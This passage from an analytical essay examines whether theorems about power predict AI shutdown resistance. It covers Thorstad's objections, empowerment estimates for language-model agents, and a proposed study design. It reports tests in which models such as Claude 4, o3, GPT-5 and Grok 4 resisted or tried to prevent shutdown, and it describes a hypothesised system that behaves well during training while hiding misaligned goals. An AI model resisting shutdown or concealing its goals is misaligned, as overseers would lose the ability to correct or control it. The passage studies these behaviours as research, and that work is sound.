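where λ is close to 1 if the model tends to run for a long time before it reaches the safe state. If it has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.9 and the limit is 110. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 10,100, so even a tiny change could remove the guarantee.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be useful. They also count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a long time first. Giving every action a one-in-a-million chance of causing shutdown would make any agent safe by this definition. A more capable language model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two will lie further apart and the guarantee will be weaker. Both theorems start from evidence that an agent accepts shutdown in one setting. They don't use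 a power score, which can't supply that kind of evidence.

### Premise shifting and motivational inertness

Thorstad raises two objections to using theorems about power to predict harmful behaviour. He calls the first "premise shifting". The argument that AI systems might disempower humanity depends on the premise that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are about agents that avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters mainly later in the argument, when someone objects that people could switch a power-seeking agent off.

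Turner and colleagues try to close this gap with a conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds little support for it in the theorems. Disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, for instance because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues' definition of power is also compatible with harmless aims, since an agent could want to be well placed to save the whales or drink green tea.

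The objection is a fair criticism of the wider argument, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about shutdown. Predicting whether a robot will leave its switch alone requires a premise about shutdown rather than world domination. Tarsney also argues for the wider claim on the grounds that most agents would want near-absolute power if they could easily get it. However, his relations often yield no prediction because they leave many ordinary choices unranked.

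Thorstad raises a more serious problem for predictions about shutdown, which he calls motivational inertness. He objects that an agent acts on the values it has, however many rearrangements of them would favour something else. The agent in his two-room example shuts itself down because it values being off at 3, the inner states on the left at 2, those on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways. Off is the single best place to end up in only 321 of them, or 19%, for an agent that maximises average reward. That figure would help to predict shutdown only if training could easily have produced the other arrangements, and the model doesn't include training.

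Retargetability partly answers the objection. Designers choose reward functions, and a different choice can produce a different agent, so at least some rearrangements correspond to agents that someone might build. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the set further by counting only goals that fit the training. Both replies still need a claim about which goals are likely, and Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the goals are equally likely is hard to defend.

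A better reply relies on how training works rather than on counting goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce the wrong goals. A system with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. This argument assumes that the system already has far-reaching misaligned goals, an assumption Thorstad would dispute. But experiments can provide evidence for or against its claim about training, whereas no experiment could turn a share of an orbit into a probability.

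### Estimating empowerment in language models

Applying any of these measures to a language model is difficult, because nobody can list all the texts it might read or write. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that estimates a form of empowerment from records of an agent's behaviour. They call it effective empowerment:

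effective empowerment = average of I(action now; later state | present state)

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The average is over the states the agent actually visits and the actions it takes, while the original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over everything the agent could do.

The method uses a text model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers. It then trains two scoring functions to distinguish what the agent observed later from observations in other records. One function receives only the present observation, while the other also receives the action. If including the action improves the score, the action carried information about what came next, and the average improvement is the estimate. The agents received tasks so that their behavior would vary, but the calculation uses no task goals or rewards.

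Song and colleagues first tested the method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which are small enough to calculate the correct values directly. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the correct values, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered the agents' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

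They then studied four models in WebArena, a set of realistic websites, and three sizes of one model in τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Setting | How effective empowerment related to task performance |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | No clear relation |
| WebArena: all results together | Correlation of 0.39 |
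| τ-bench: airline | Larger models scored higher on both |
| τ-bench: retail | Smaller models had more empowerment but did worse |
| τ-bench: all results together | Correlation of 0.71 |

The exceptions show that the score measures influence, whether or not that influence helps with the task. In the retail tasks, small models made many kinds of invalid request and received many kinds of error message, which counted as influence. On the Reddit tasks, one model often went to outside websites, which raised its score without helping it finish the task. Song and colleagues recommend using empowerment to supplement measures of success. The high correlations within some websites are encouraging, but the study compared too few models to establish a general rule.

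The test most relevant to safety used a website where the agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could do its task. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored about −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from approximation error. The method can therefore help identify when an agent gains access to more of a system. It doesn't show that the agent wanted access for its own sake, because the task required it to log in.

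Effective empowerment poorly predicts how an agent treats shutdown. Like the directed-information version of empowerment, it is zero for an agent whose actions are fully predictable. A robot that always leaves its off switch working therefore gets the same score at that step as one that always disables it.

### Tests of whether language models accept shutdown

Several groups have tested language models' responses to shutdown directly. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to prevent this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems.

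The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Schlatter and colleagues told it that shutdown took priority over the current task, but in only 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

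Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, looked at whether the models had misunderstood. Three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained what complying involved. Resistance also disappeared when the instructions said the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A strong desire to survive should have made the models resist more in this case, so conflicting or unclear instructions seem a better explanation of the original results.

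Thorstad concludes that these tests provide little evidence that models would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, because the task was harmless, it was a single study, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model. This is reasonable, but the last point applies only to the later conditions. Without an instruction to comply, the three most capable models all usually kept working. The results also don't show how models released after 2025 behave.

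The tests record behaviour, not power. Changing the instructions cut GPT-5's rate of resistance from around 90% to zero without changing what it was able to do. Its empowerment in the original sense was therefore the same in both conditions, as was its POWER under any fixed distribution over goals. A low rate of resistance isn't a sign of low power, since a model can be able to prevent a shutdown without doing so. A model that fails to prevent a shutdown may also have tried to.

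### What a study linking the two would need

To find out whether power affects resistance, researchers would have to change an agent's options while keeping its instructions the same. At the hub, they could vary the number of jobs that remain open if the robot keeps running. Different explanations of its behaviour then lead to different predictions:

| Jobs open to a running robot | Its POWER | Resists if its goal is random | Resists if it only wants to do job A | Resists if it always obeys shutdown requests |
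|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (job A) | 1/2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 9/10 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The table uses independent, uniformly distributed rewards for the random goals, and assumes that resisting has no downside and always works. Power would help predict resistance if the rate of resistance rose with the number of jobs. If the rate stayed level, the agent's goal or training would be a better explanation.

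The researchers would have to calculate power from a description of the environment, because if they estimated it from the agent's behaviour, as Song and colleagues do, the score would already reflect the resistance they wanted to predict. They would also need to check that the agent understood both the shutdown request and the new options, because an agent can't act on an option it hasn't noticed.

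The study should vary the wording of the instructions separately from the number of jobs, because wording had a large effect in Schlatter and colleagues' tests. It should include several kinds of task, including some in which the agent must lose some reward to resist. If a robot has to give up 0.05 of its reward to disable the switch, it should do so only when it expects to lose more than that by being shut down. The researchers would also need evidence that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested.
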